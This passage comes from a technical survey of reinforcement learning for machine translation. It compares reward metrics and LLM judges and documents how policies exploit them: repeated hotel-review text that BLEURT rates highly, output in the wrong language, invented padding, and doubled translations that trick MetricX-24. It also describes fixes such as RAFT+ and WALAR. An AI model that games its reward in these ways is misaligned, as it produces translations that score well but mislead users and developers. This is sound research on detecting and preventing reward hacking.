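| Dyula | 18.03 | 22.50 | 20.13 |
| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.61 | 47.38 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 52.79 | 53.31 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 43.97 | 45.36 |

Translation improved for all six languages, and the round-trip reward did better than back-translation for four of them. Unlike back-translation, the round-trip method does not need text in the target language.

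A model trained this way could learn to write an intermediate text that is easy to turn back into English but isn't a good translation, or even to copy the English. To check for this, Attia and Fikri measured the probability of the translations under separate language models for each target language. Probability rose in five languages and fell slightly in Bhojpuri, which suggests that the model wasn't producing gibberish. The higher scores against human references suggest that it wasn't copying the English wholesale either.

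Better reconstruction can still leave a serious mistake in the translation. In one test sentence, the writer keeps dog treats on hand. According to Attia and Fikri's English glosses, the original model's Friulian translation was about keeping "the houses handy", and the trained model's was about having "the dogs' bells in my hand". The trained model's version mentions the dogs, so it shares more text with the source, but neither translation would make sense to a reader.

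Another experiment used BLEURT as the reward for Central Aymara. BLEURT compared two English sentences, which should suit it well. The BLEURT score rose quickly, but the chrF++ score of the Aymara translations collapsed. Simple character overlap was apparently harder to exploit here than a learned metric.

### Adapting TranslateGemma to Valencian

Valencian is a western variety of Catalan with some distinctive words and word forms. TranslateGemma has a single language code for all of Catalan and mostly produces the eastern standard. In *Enhancing LLM Translation Performance for Spanish–Valencian through Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrero Castelló (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter TranslateGemma on 50,000 pairs of Spanish and Valencian news sentences, then started two separate GRPO runs from the fine-tuned model.

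One run's reward combined chrF with a naturalness classifier, whose weight rose during training to a maximum of 30%. The classifier estimated whether a person or a machine had written a translation, and was right about 75% of the time. It was trained only on standard eastern Catalan because there was too little human-translated Valencian. The other run's reward was 50% chrF, 30% COMET and 20% lexical variety (the share of distinct words in the output), with a penalty for copying the Spanish.

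To measure the dialect directly, Guerrero Castelló listed 35 pairs of competing forms, such as Valencian "hui" and eastern "avui" for "today". The last column gives the share of cases in which the model chose the Valencian form:

| Model | chrF | BLEU | COMET | Valencian forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma 4B | 69.02 | 39.22 | 0.906 | 3.2% |
| After SFT | 83.16 | 60.16 | 0.934 | 41.0% |
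| SFT, then chrF and classifier | 81.65 | 56.94 | 0.926 | 15.9% |
| SFT, then chrF, COMET and variety | 84.68 | 62.16 | 0.936 | 36.2% |

The run with the classifier undid much of what the model had learned in SFT. It even lowered chrF, which was the larger part of the reward. Guerrero Castelló attributes this to the classifier treating Valencian forms as unnatural. The model's word choice is consistent with that explanation. After SFT it always used the Valencian possessive "seua", but after this run it did so only 45% of the time.

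The other run improved on SFT in all five metrics that Guerrero Castelló reports but produced fewer Valencian forms. Its use of "hui" rose from 71% to 86%, but its use of "vore" ("to see") fell from 83% to 17%. Replacing one short word barely changes a sentence's chrF score, and COMET may treat the word and its replacement as synonyms.

This run had twice as many training sentences and steps as the classifier run, so the comparison between the rewards is not entirely fair. However, the amount of training cannot easily explain why the classifier run fell below its starting point.

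### Comparing the rewards

| Starting model | Reward | Improved | Unchanged or harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, with SFT | MetricX and four others | Both metrics, and human ratings in seven of ten pairs | German level, Japanese names worse |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BLEU | BLEU | Learned metrics worse for Chinese to English |
| Qwen2.5 7B | COMETKiwi | Both learned metrics | BLEU worse |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BLEU and COMETKiwi | All three metrics | COMETKiwi gain smaller than with COMETKiwi alone |
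| NLLB-200 | COMETKiwi and LaBSE | chrF++, most of all in Traditional Chinese | Arabic flat in the smaller model, Tibetan unstable |
| NLLB-200 | Round-trip chrF++ | chrF++ in all six languages | Bhojpuri slightly less fluent |
| NLLB-200 | Round-trip BLEURT | BLEURT | Aymara translations collapsed |
| TranslateGemma 4B, after SFT | chrF and classifier | None of the reported measures | All metrics and Valencian forms worse |
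| TranslateGemma 4B, after SFT | chrF, COMET and variety | All five metrics | Somewhat fewer Valencian forms |

Combining a lexical metric with a learned one gave the most balanced results in both the Qwen2.5 and Valencian projects. Both projects had human references, while Google's chrF reward relied on synthetic ones and was therefore less effective at balancing MetricX.

How much reinforcement learning adds to SFT depends on the project. For Valencian, SFT raised chrF by 14.1 points and the better GRPO run added another 1.5. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning did better than SFT, but only on metrics related to the reward. A developer should therefore run the same human evaluation on the SFT model as on the final one. For TranslateGemma, this would have shown which training stage introduced the errors in Japanese names.

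When a project has a specific requirement, a small test for it can reveal damage that general metrics miss. Guerrero Castelló's list of 35 word pairs, which needs no neural network, detected a loss of Valencian forms in a model that had improved on all five metrics.

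## Bad translations that learned metrics score highly, and rules that block them

A learned metric can do well in WMT's tests just by ranking the output of working translation systems. In reinforcement learning, it also has to give low scores to output that no competition entry would contain, such as a hotel review in place of a news report. A few lines of code can detect much of this output because it is so unlike a translation, and developers now build such checks into the reward.

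### BLEURT and the hotel review

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on six metrics, one at a time, to see how optimizing each metric would change the translations. They used minimum risk training, in which the model produces 12 candidates for each source sentence and is updated to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The experiments covered German, Chinese and Finnish, each into and out of English.

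Training on BLEURT raised the English-to-German model's BLEURT score by 15% but lowered its BLEU score to zero. The model had learned to write about hotels, and its most frequent output was repeated praise for a hotel's location and helpful staff. It produced this exact text for 689 of the 3,003 news sentences in the test set, and a nearly identical text for another 386.

BLEURT compares a candidate with a reference and takes no account of the source. Yan and colleagues scored the German hotel text against three arbitrary references:

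| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel text |
|---|---|
| "123" | 0.869 |
| "a" | 0.897 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.834 |

For comparison, the best English-to-German entry in WMT's 2022 competition averaged 0.779 on the same version of BLEURT, according to *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

Scores on other metrics fell sharply when BLEURT guided translation out of English, but stayed fairly steady for translation into English. Shu and colleagues saw no such drop in their earlier BLEURT experiments, possibly because these all had English as the target.

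The result was worse because Yan and colleagues kept each model's highest-scoring checkpoint on the metric it was trained on. For translation into English, BLEURT scores peaked after 100 to 550 updates. For translation out of English, they kept rising for 1,400 to 5,750 updates, so the highest-scoring checkpoint had already collapsed.

They trace the hotel text to the English–German training corpus, which contains many hotel reviews with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable". The model can therefore produce such sentences easily. They suggest that BLEURT overrates this text because some of its own training data comes from the same corpora. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining BLEURT without the reviews.

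BARTScore is a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text. A German-to-English model trained with this metric as its reward produced a different universal translation, which repeated the word "Mallorca!" over and over.

Yan and colleagues found two remedies. One mixes the BLEURT objective with the ordinary SFT loss on human translations. With 40% or 60% of the weight on BLEURT, scores on the other metrics no longer fell. A developer who has only source texts cannot use this remedy.

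The other remedy combines BLEURT with a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET. To measure repetition, the researchers calculated the entropy of the outputs on the test set. With BLEURT alone it was 6.58 bits, about the variety of 96 equally common texts. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically every output was different.

Combining metrics works only if they do not share the same flaw. Yan and colleagues also found that metrics built on the same pre-trained network tend to rise and fall together during training. Pairing COMET with another metric built on XLM-RoBERTa therefore probably offers less protection than pairing it with BLEURT, which is built on a different network.

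### Padding and the wrong language

He and colleagues studied errors that ordinary translation systems do make from time to time. One of their sources is a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. They scored three outputs with COMET-QE-DA, an early QE version of COMET. The table also applies the GRPO formula to the scores as an illustration:

| Output | Score | GRPO advantage | Advantage after subtracting 10 for errors |
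|---|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" (correct) | 2.84 | −1.32 | +1.41 |
| The same heading, plus five invented tips on responsible drinking | 5.60 | +1.11 | −0.56 |
| The heading in German instead of English | 4.58 | +0.21 | −0.84 |

The average score is 4.34 and the standard deviation is 1.14, so GRPO would make the correct translation less likely and both bad ones more likely. He et al. used RAFT instead, with eight candidates per source. Given these three outputs, RAFT would fine-tune the policy on the padded one and discard the correct one.

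Such errors can stay rare for most of a run and then surge. If RAFT selects a few padded translations in one round, the model produces more of them in the next. A developer who checks samples only at the start can easily miss the surge, so it is worth logging the length ratio and the share of outputs in the wrong language throughout training.

The researchers tested three QE models, two policies and two groups of languages, one with plenty of data and one with little. With COMET-QE-DA, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four combinations of policy and language group. The worst case was NLLB-200 with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the languages with little data. RAFT+ is the version with added rules:

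| Direction | COMET-22, SFT | COMET-22, RAFT | COMET-22, RAFT+ | BLEURT, SFT | BLEURT, RAFT | BLEURT, RAFT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

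Under plain RAFT, average COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18.0 and chrF by 18.8. The team read the outputs and found many off-target translations, which were in a language other than the one requested.

The rise in average COMET comes mostly from Czech-to-Ukrainian translation. In that direction, the collapsed model scores higher than the repaired one on COMET (73.8 vs. 72.0) but much lower on chrF (10.3 vs. 43.3).

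COMET-22 can score an accurate translation into the wrong language higher than a poor translation into the right one, even though it takes a reference as input. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* tested this by swapping one system's translations between target languages. When the task was English to Ukrainian, the system's Ukrainian translations scored 0.832, its Russian translations 0.807 and its Chinese translations 0.540. Unrelated but fluent Ukrainian sentences scored 0.472, and empty outputs scored 0.329. CometKiwi takes no reference, so its input does not specify which language the user wanted.

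### The length and language penalties in RAFT+

RAFT+ subtracts a penalty $P$ from the reward of any output with an unusual length or the wrong language:

$$R^+(x,y) = \begin{cases} R(x,y) - P & \text{if } \lvert y \rvert / \lvert x \rvert \notin [L, U] \text{ or } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ R(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lvert y \rvert / \lvert x \rvert$ is the output's length in tokens divided by the source's length. The language check uses a language identification program, a small classifier that guesses the language of a text. He and colleagues set $P$ to infinity, so RAFT never selects an output that fails a check. GRPO needs a finite penalty, because one infinite reward would make the group's average meaningless. The last column of the whisky table shows that a penalty of 10 is enough to turn the update in the right direction.

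For each language pair, the length limits $L$ and $U$ cover only the most common half of the length ratios in the SFT data, so about half of the human translations that the policy learned from would fail the check. RAFT can tolerate this because it needs only one acceptable candidate out of eight, but GRPO would train the policy against every good translation outside the range. A GRPO user could instead set the limits at, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles. These wider limits should still catch the invented drinking tips, which make the output about four times as long as it should be.

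The rules fixed the worst case, bringing average BLEURT to 65.9 and chrF to 49.8, both well above the SFT model's scores. They also did little harm to Llama 2, which had not gone wrong when trained on the same languages with the same evaluator. Its BLEURT was 69.6 without the rules and 69.5 with them.

The rules did not help in every case. With UniTE as the reward and NLLB-200 as the policy, BLEURT for the languages with plenty of data was 61.2 after SFT, 61.0 with RAFT and 60.5 with RAFT+. He et al. suspect that this policy was exploiting errors unrelated to length or language.

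Professional translators judged RAFT+ as good as or better than the SFT model in 92.5% of English-to-Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese-to-English cases. The comparison left out plain RAFT, so the results support the method as a whole but don't show how much the rules contributed. There was no human evaluation for Ukrainian or Czech, where the rules made the largest difference to the metric scores.

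### Five flaws in MetricX and xCOMET

Newer evaluators have similar weaknesses. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu and colleagues trained policies on MetricX-24 without references and collected the kinds of bad output that training reinforced. Four of their examples come from one English sentence, which says that USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee both want to make sport as safe as possible. The task was to translate it into Chinese:

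| Flaw | Output | xCOMET (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | A Korean translation | 97.9 | 2.36 |
| Non-translation | An English paraphrase | 99.2 | 3.08 |
| Self-generated reference | A Chinese translation that gets both organisations' names wrong, the label "Chinese translation:", and the same translation again | 90.0 | 2.91 |
| Over-translation | A Chinese translation with an added remark that athletes need not worry about safety | 81.1 | 2.05 |

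The fifth flaw is under-translation, or leaving out content. All four MetricX scores are below 5, the MQM penalty for a single major error. Scores were even better for other sentences. When the task was to translate a French sentence into German, a French paraphrase got 0.37 and an Italian translation got 0.35.

Liu and colleagues do not give scores for correct translations of these sentences, so the examples show that the mistakes lower the score only slightly, but do not show that bad translations outscore good ones. The training results are clearer. LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, used the wrong language in 7.67% of its translations before training and in 92.43% after training on MetricX alone.

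A policy creates a self-generated reference by writing its translation twice. This exploits the way MetricX-24 accepts an optional reference. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *MetricX-24* that the input is one continuous text containing the source, the candidate and, if there is one, the reference, each after a short label. The repeated translation makes an input meant to contain only a source and a candidate look as if it also has a matching reference. Liu and colleagues conclude that this triggers the network's reference-based behaviour and earns a high score.

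The training data of MetricX-24 probably makes the trick more effective, because it includes artificial examples in which the candidate is identical to the reference, labelled with a perfect score of 0. The developers also tested the metric on duplicated translations, and it ranked the duplicate below the original in 99% of cases. However, that test used a reference and put only a space between the two copies, while the exploit works without a reference and puts a label between them.

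xCOMET has a similar design. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, added artificial hallucinations to the training data, including sequences of two to four words repeated up to ten times, but they do not mention repeating a whole translation.

This exploit appeared only in a very small policy, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, which wrote its own references in every output. Two models with 8 billion parameters never did this, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

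The wrong-language and non-translation flaws exist because MetricX-24 has no input for the target language. It scores whether two texts have the same meaning, so a Korean translation or an English paraphrase can score well. The artificial errors in its training data don't help, because they include gibberish and unrelated sentences but no accurate translations into the wrong language. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) adds the names of both languages to the input of MetricX-25. This gives the metric the information it needs, but the paper tests it only on existing translations, so it is unclear how well it would withstand reinforcement learning.

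Omissions and additions are difficult for learned metrics because human ratings contain few examples of them. Most competition entries translate the whole text. The 2023 version of MetricX ranked a shortened translation below the complete one in only 58% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training on artificial examples raised this to 96% in the 2024 version. Juraska and colleagues made these examples by deleting a whole sentence or cutting 20% to 80% of the words from the end, so a policy that drops a short phrase from the middle produces a different kind of omission. None of the artificial errors consist of plausible extra content.

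### How WALAR combines three checks

Liu and colleagues call their method WALAR. In its reward, F1 is the word-alignment score:

$$R = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language} \\ -\text{MetricX} + 20 \times \text{F1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To calculate F1, a multilingual network turns every word of the source and the output into a vector. The program then pairs words whose vectors are similar enough in both directions. If the source has $m$ words, the output has $n$ and the program finds $a$ pairs, then

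$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{n} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{a}{m} \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

Extra content increases $n$ without adding pairs, which lowers precision. Missing content reduces $a$, which lowers recall.

Take the German sentence "Dem Feuer konnte Einhalt geboten werden", which has six words. The MetricX scores below are invented, and the pairs come from matching each word by hand with at most one other:

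| Output | Words | Pairs | F1 | MetricX | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The fire could be stopped" | 5 | 5 | 0.91 | 2 | 16.2 |
| "The fire could be stopped before anyone was hurt" | 9 | 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 12.3 |
| A copy of the German sentence | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0 | −25 |

MetricX alone would rank the second output higher, even though it contains an invented fact. The alignment score reverses the order. The method also needs the language check, because without it the copy would earn a reward of 20, the highest possible in this example.

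Scoring alignment also creates an incentive to leave some source words untranslated, since a word always matches itself. The team found that GlotLID, their language identification program, often missed outputs that mixed two languages, so they use a second program, MaskLID, to find and remove passages in another language before calculating the alignment score.

The published definition allows a word to belong to several pairs, so if a policy outputs its translation twice, both copies of each word may match the source and keep F1 high. WALAR was not tested against this, because the larger models did not produce repeated text. A length limit like the one in RAFT+ would catch a doubled translation with almost no extra computation.

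Other work also uses word alignment in training. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) uses a word aligner to build preference data meant to reduce hallucination and omission. *TAT-R1* (2025) rewards correct translations of key terms and divides the reward by the output's length, because a policy could otherwise get more matches by writing more. WALAR uses precision for the same purpose.

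### What each check contributes

WALAR needs only source texts. The training set contained 254,000 sentences covering 1,016 translation directions, and the researchers tested the models on 1,414 directions between seven main languages and about a hundred others. They used spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts word fragments so that it works across many writing systems, and xCOMET with references. Because xCOMET can overrate the wrong language, they gave such outputs a score of 0. These are the results for LLaMAX:

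| Reward | spBLEU, from main languages | spBLEU, into main languages | xCOMET, from main languages | xCOMET, into main languages | Wrong language | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.73 | 18.81 | 65.73 | 69.46 | 7.67% | 83.0 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 3.27 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 92.43% | 40.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 13.71 | 70.84 | 72.95 | 3.96% | 79.1 |
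| MetricX, language check and alignment | 18.11 | 20.87 | 70.25 | 72.43 | 4.44% | 65.2 |

The language check is responsible for the recovery from almost total failure. Adding alignment then raises spBLEU by 6 to 7 points and brings the translations close to the references' average length of 62.0 tokens. Liu and colleagues write that the full reward does best on both metrics, but xCOMET is about half a point higher without alignment.

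They attribute the low spBLEU without alignment to over-translation. Length alone can't explain it, because the untrained model's translations were even longer and had a higher spBLEU. Training on MetricX may also have moved the wording away from the references, as training on COMETKiwi did in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Since alignment favours word-for-word translation, some of the gain in spBLEU may reflect more literal wording instead of better translation.

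The team also varied the weight of the alignment score. These are averages on a separate validation set:

| Weight of F1 | spBLEU | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 5.35 | 71.09 |

Raising the alignment weight up to 20 improves spBLEU but mostly worsens scores on the neural metrics. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trust spBLEU more, given that the reward contains MetricX and that learned metrics are weaker in languages with little data. This is reasonable, but a weight of 5 gives about 80% of the gain in spBLEU and has the best xCOMET score in the table. At 25 all three measures get worse, so 20 is close to the point where the method starts to fail. For a new project, 5 or 10 looks like a safer starting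 point.

Across all 1,414 directions, WALAR raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. Fine-tuning once on the best of 32 samples reached 18.82, which is about 70% of the gain without reinforcement learning. Other models improved less. The 4-billion-parameter TranslateGemma rose from 16.01 to 16.97, and Qwen3 8B rose from 13.75 to 14.25. The older NLLB-200, with only 1.3 billion parameters, still scores higher than all three, at 24.32.

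An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also scored LLaMAX higher after training, with an average of 67.03 out of 100 compared with 57.25 before. This is better evidence than the MetricX scores because Gemini was not part of the reward. However, the team gave a translation the minimum judge score whenever GlotLID identified it as being in the wrong language, and GlotLID was part of the reward. If a policy learned to exploit a mistake in GlotLID, the judge's average would not show it.

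Native speakers then compared translations by LLaMAX before and after training, without a fixed order that would reveal which was which:

| Direction | Trained model better | Equal | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The annotators clearly preferred the trained model, especially for Kannada. They did not compare the full reward with the version without alignment, so the case for including alignment depends on spBLEU and output length.

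### Errors that pass the checks

A translation can have the right length, the right language and a counterpart for every source word and still be wrong. He and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not detect hallucinations, meaning fluent content with no basis in the source. WALAR can detect added content more easily than replaced content. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) found that COMET is not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. If a policy writes 50 where the source has 15, the length and language stay the same, and the aligner may well pair the two numbers because they play the same role in the sentence.

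Even if the aligner rejects the pair, the penalty is small. For a 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation, losing one pair lowers F1 by 0.05 and the reward by only 1 point, compared with 5 points for a major error in MQM. Numbers are easy to check separately, since a program can extract the digits from the source and the output and compare them. Names are harder because many change spelling between languages.

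Language identification is least reliable for rare languages, where developers most need it. Suppose the language identifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct translations into some language. With eight translations per source, about a third of the groups will contain at least one wrongly rejected translation. If the other seven have similar rewards, the rejected translation gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each of the others about +0.4, so GRPO pushes hardest against a translation that may be the best in the group. If the identifier doesn't recognise the language at all, all eight get −25 and the policy learns nothing from them.

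GlotLID covers more than 1,600 languages, but closely related varieties remain a problem. A program that only reports "Arabic" will accept standard Arabic when the task is Egyptian Arabic. A list of distinctive words, like the one Guerrero Castelló made for Valencian, may work better here. Without a language check, training a new reward model is no safer than using an existing metric. Yang and colleagues trained two reward models and saw policies drift into English under both.

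The alignment score also penalises good translations that depart from the structure of the source. The reference for the German sentence above is "They were able to control the fire". Only four of its seven words ("the", "fire", "able" and "control") have rough counterparts in the German, so its F1 is 8/13, or 0.62, lower than the 0.67 for the output with an invented fact. The reference receives almost 6 points less reward than "The fire could be stopped", a difference larger than the penalty for a major error. The effect would be strongest for idioms, slogans and literary texts.

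Before training, developers can measure how much these rules penalize good translations by running the checks on a few hundred trusted human translations. The share that fails the length or language check is an estimate of the false-alarm rate. If skilled translators' freer versions regularly get a lower total reward than literal machine translations of the same sentences, the alignment weight is too high for that kind of text.

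## Using an LLM judge as the reward

MetricX-24 doesn't take the target language as an input, but a developer can specify the language in an LLM judge's prompt and prohibit added comments there too. The judge must still distinguish between similar candidates, even after a policy has trained against it for hundreds of steps.

### Ways to present candidates to a judge

The simplest judge reads the source and one translation and returns a score. GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM also read one translation at a time, but list its errors instead.

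A pairwise judge reads two translations and picks the better one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns these choices into rewards by giving each candidate the share of the other candidates in its group that it beats. If the judge orders four candidates consistently, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The average is 0.5 however good the candidates are, so the reward curve can't show whether the policy is improving. The team instead tracked progress by comparing the policy's outputs with GPT-4o's.

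A group judge reads all the candidates for a source at once and ranks them. A rubric judge checks an output against a list of requirements. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) applied this method to tasks without an exact check. In the earlier example, a delivery "within 10 to 15 minutes" became "for 10 to 15 minutes". A rubric might give 5 points for the correct deadline, 2 for adding nothing and 1 for keeping the form of a question. The faulty translation would get 3 of the 8 points, or 0.375, while xCOMET gave it 0.96. But the rubric only catches the error if its author foresaw that the deadline could be mistranslated.

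| Form | What the judge reads in one call | Calls for eight candidates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | One translation | 8 | Many tied scores |
| Pairwise choice | Two translations | 28 | Cost |
| Group ranking | All eight translations | 1 | Scores have no fixed meaning |
| Rubric | One translation and a list of requirements | 8 | Misses errors that are not on the list |

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues found that, on the same hardware, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with single scores.

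The judge can be a large outside model, a small model trained for the purpose or the policy itself.

### DeepTrans

*DeepTrans* (Wang, Meng and Zhou) uses an LLM judge for literary translation because learned metrics agree poorly with people on literary text and good references are hard to collect. The judge is DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters. It scores Chinese translations of sentences from English books, and most of these sentences contain metaphors or similes.

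Their policy started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned it on 4,000 ordinary translations that DeepSeek-R1 had written out with its reasoning. They then ran GRPO on about 19,000 literary sentences, without any translations of them. Each output consists of some reasoning followed by a translation, and earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ T + 20H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

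Here $T$ is the judge's score for the translation, from 0 to 100, and $H$ is its grade for the reasoning, which is 0, 1 or 2. A translation that scores 80 after detailed reasoning gets a reward of 120, while one that scores 90 after shallow reasoning gets only 90.

The bonus for reasoning is large, but without it the policy soon stopped reasoning and scored worse on every metric. When required to write at least ten tokens of reasoning, the policy produced only stock phrases, much like the near-empty reasoning that Feng and colleagues saw.

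The table shows results on the literary test set. For the two human columns, five evaluators picked the best and worst of four systems' translations of 200 samples. Each number in those columns is the share of times a system was picked as best minus the share it was picked as worst.

| Model | GPT-4o, 5-point scale | GPT-4o, 100-point scale | CometKiwi | Human, accuracy | Human, literary quality |
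|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.62 | 66.21 | 70.36 | – | – |
| After SFT | 3.94 | 66.72 | 71.49 | −0.291 | −0.269 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.21 | 75.38 | 71.82 | 0.221 | 0.265 |

The headline gain of 16.3% is the rise from 3.62 to 4.21 on the 5-point scale, and more than half of it came from SFT. On the 100-point scale, almost all of the gain came from reinforcement learning, but GPT-4o scored the translations with the same prompt that DeepSeek-V3 used to give rewards. The human ratings are the best evidence that reinforcement learning helped, because they compare the model before and after it, which Google's tests of TranslateGemma did not.

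Partway through training, after 300 steps, the policy's translations had taken on the vocabulary of classical Chinese literature, which Wang and colleagues consider unsuitable for most modern readers. They attribute this change to a preference of the reward judge. CometKiwi scores had dropped sharply, but GPT-4o, a second LLM judge, still rated these translations above those of the SFT model.

By step 600 the policy had stopped using the style. The same happened in a run with a 5-point reward scale, but with a 3-point scale the style grew stronger. The researchers argue that a coarse scale hides small improvements, so the policy gets no extra reward for moving away from a style that already scores well. This is plausible, but it rests on only three runs.

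DeepSeek-V3 occupied eight GPUs during training, as many as the policy did, even though the policy has only 7 billion parameters.

### SSR-Zero, a policy that grades itself

In *SSR-Zero*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the model being trained as its own judge. The model, initially the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 without instruction tuning, writes 16 translations of each sentence and then, under a second prompt, scores each one from 0 to 100. Under that prompt, it should give a zero if the output is in the wrong language, contains irrelevant text or offers several translations. Because the same network translates and judges, each update changes how it does both. Training used 13,130 sentences, half English and half Chinese, without reference translations.

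The team defends this apparently circular setup by arguing that the starting model can already translate and assess translations but hasn't learned to do so reliably. GRPO also needs only the order of the candidates, so a judge that scores them all too highly does no harm. Judges tend to favour text from their own model family, but this matters less here because every candidate comes from the same model.

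These scores are averages of large versions of CometKiwi and xCOMET over three test sets:

| Model or reward | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 73.97 | 75.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.19 | 81.82 |
| Trained with a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 86.75 | 83.96 |
| Trained with the policy as its own judge | 87.37 | 86.39 |
| Trained with CometKiwi | 87.90 | 86.75 |
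| Trained with the policy and COMET together | 88.00 | 87.19 |

The self-grading policy did better than one graded by a frozen copy of the same starting model. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning to translate also improved the model's judgement. CometKiwi did slightly better still as a reward, though it had the advantage of being closely related to both test metrics.

The gain over the starting model overstates how much the policy learned about translation. Putting one example translation in the prompt raised the starting model's Chinese-to-English xCOMET score from 79.52 to 89.39, while self-grading raised it to 92.64. One example therefore provides about three quarters of the gain from self-grading for Chinese to English, and about half for English to Chinese.

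Two bilingual annotators also rated 200 segments in each direction. For English to Chinese, they gave SSR-Zero an average of 85.65 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 82.90. For Chinese to English, the averages were 91.05 and 89.69. These leads are small for a sample of this size.

The team also trained on 3,000 sentences for each of two languages with less data. The CometKiwi score rose from 16.26 to 79.05 for English to Kazakh, but only from 15.01 to 23.47 for English to Gujarati. CometKiwi can overrate text in the wrong language, and the human evaluation did not include Kazakh, so someone who reads Kazakh needs to check such a large gain.

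When a policy grades its own translations, it has no outside signal to correct the mistakes it misses. The team acknowledges this risk, and adding COMET to the reward is one way to reduce it.

### Score saturation

A Chinese restaurant notice offers a literal "seven-five discount", meaning customers pay 75% of the price. One translation reads "All menu items are 25% off today" and another "All menu items are 75% off today". When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored them separately, it gave both 10 out of 10. When it scored them together, it gave the first a 10 and the second a 1.

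The example comes from *GRRM*, by Yang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SSR-Zero. They use the term "score saturation" when a judge gives the top score to translations of different quality. With GRPO, two scores of 10 would not discourage the false discount.

Across seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to 28–64% of translations when it scored them one at a time, and to 22–40% when it scored them in groups. For DeepSeek-R1, the share fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

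Another way to reduce ties, used by Liu and colleagues, is to average all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. If a judge gives 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 9, the reward is 8.4. This separates candidates that the judge is slightly unsure about, but it probably wouldn't help with the restaurant notice if the judge was confident that both translations were perfect.

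To see how well judges order translations, the GRRM team calculated ranking accuracy. For every pair of candidates, the judge has to match the correct answer, which is that one is better or that the two are equal. Five of the test sets use human ratings. A sixth, the challenge set, contains idioms, slang and specialist terms, and pairs an expert's translation with a machine's. These are the percentages of correct pairs:

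| Evaluator | Sees candidates | Average of all six sets | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 40.04 | 44.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Singly | 56.17 | 51.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Together | 70.11 | 88.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Singly | 51.69 | 47.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Together | 67.73 | 81.82 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | Singly | 60.16 | 46.72 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | Singly | 62.11 | 58.84 |
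| Trained single-output judge | Singly | 48.56 | 38.38 |
| GRRM | Together | 64.38 | 73.93 |

Gemini's average rises from 56.17% to 70.11% when it is given the candidates together. Much of the gain comes from the challenge set, but the average still rises from 57.2% to 66.4% on the five human-rated sets alone.

The results for GRRM, the team's own model, depend even more on the challenge set. GRRM averages 62.5% on the five human-rated sets, compared with 62.8% for CometKiwi-XXL, so its advantage over CometKiwi is confined to the challenge set's difficult expressions. The challenge set also assumes that the expert's translation is always better.

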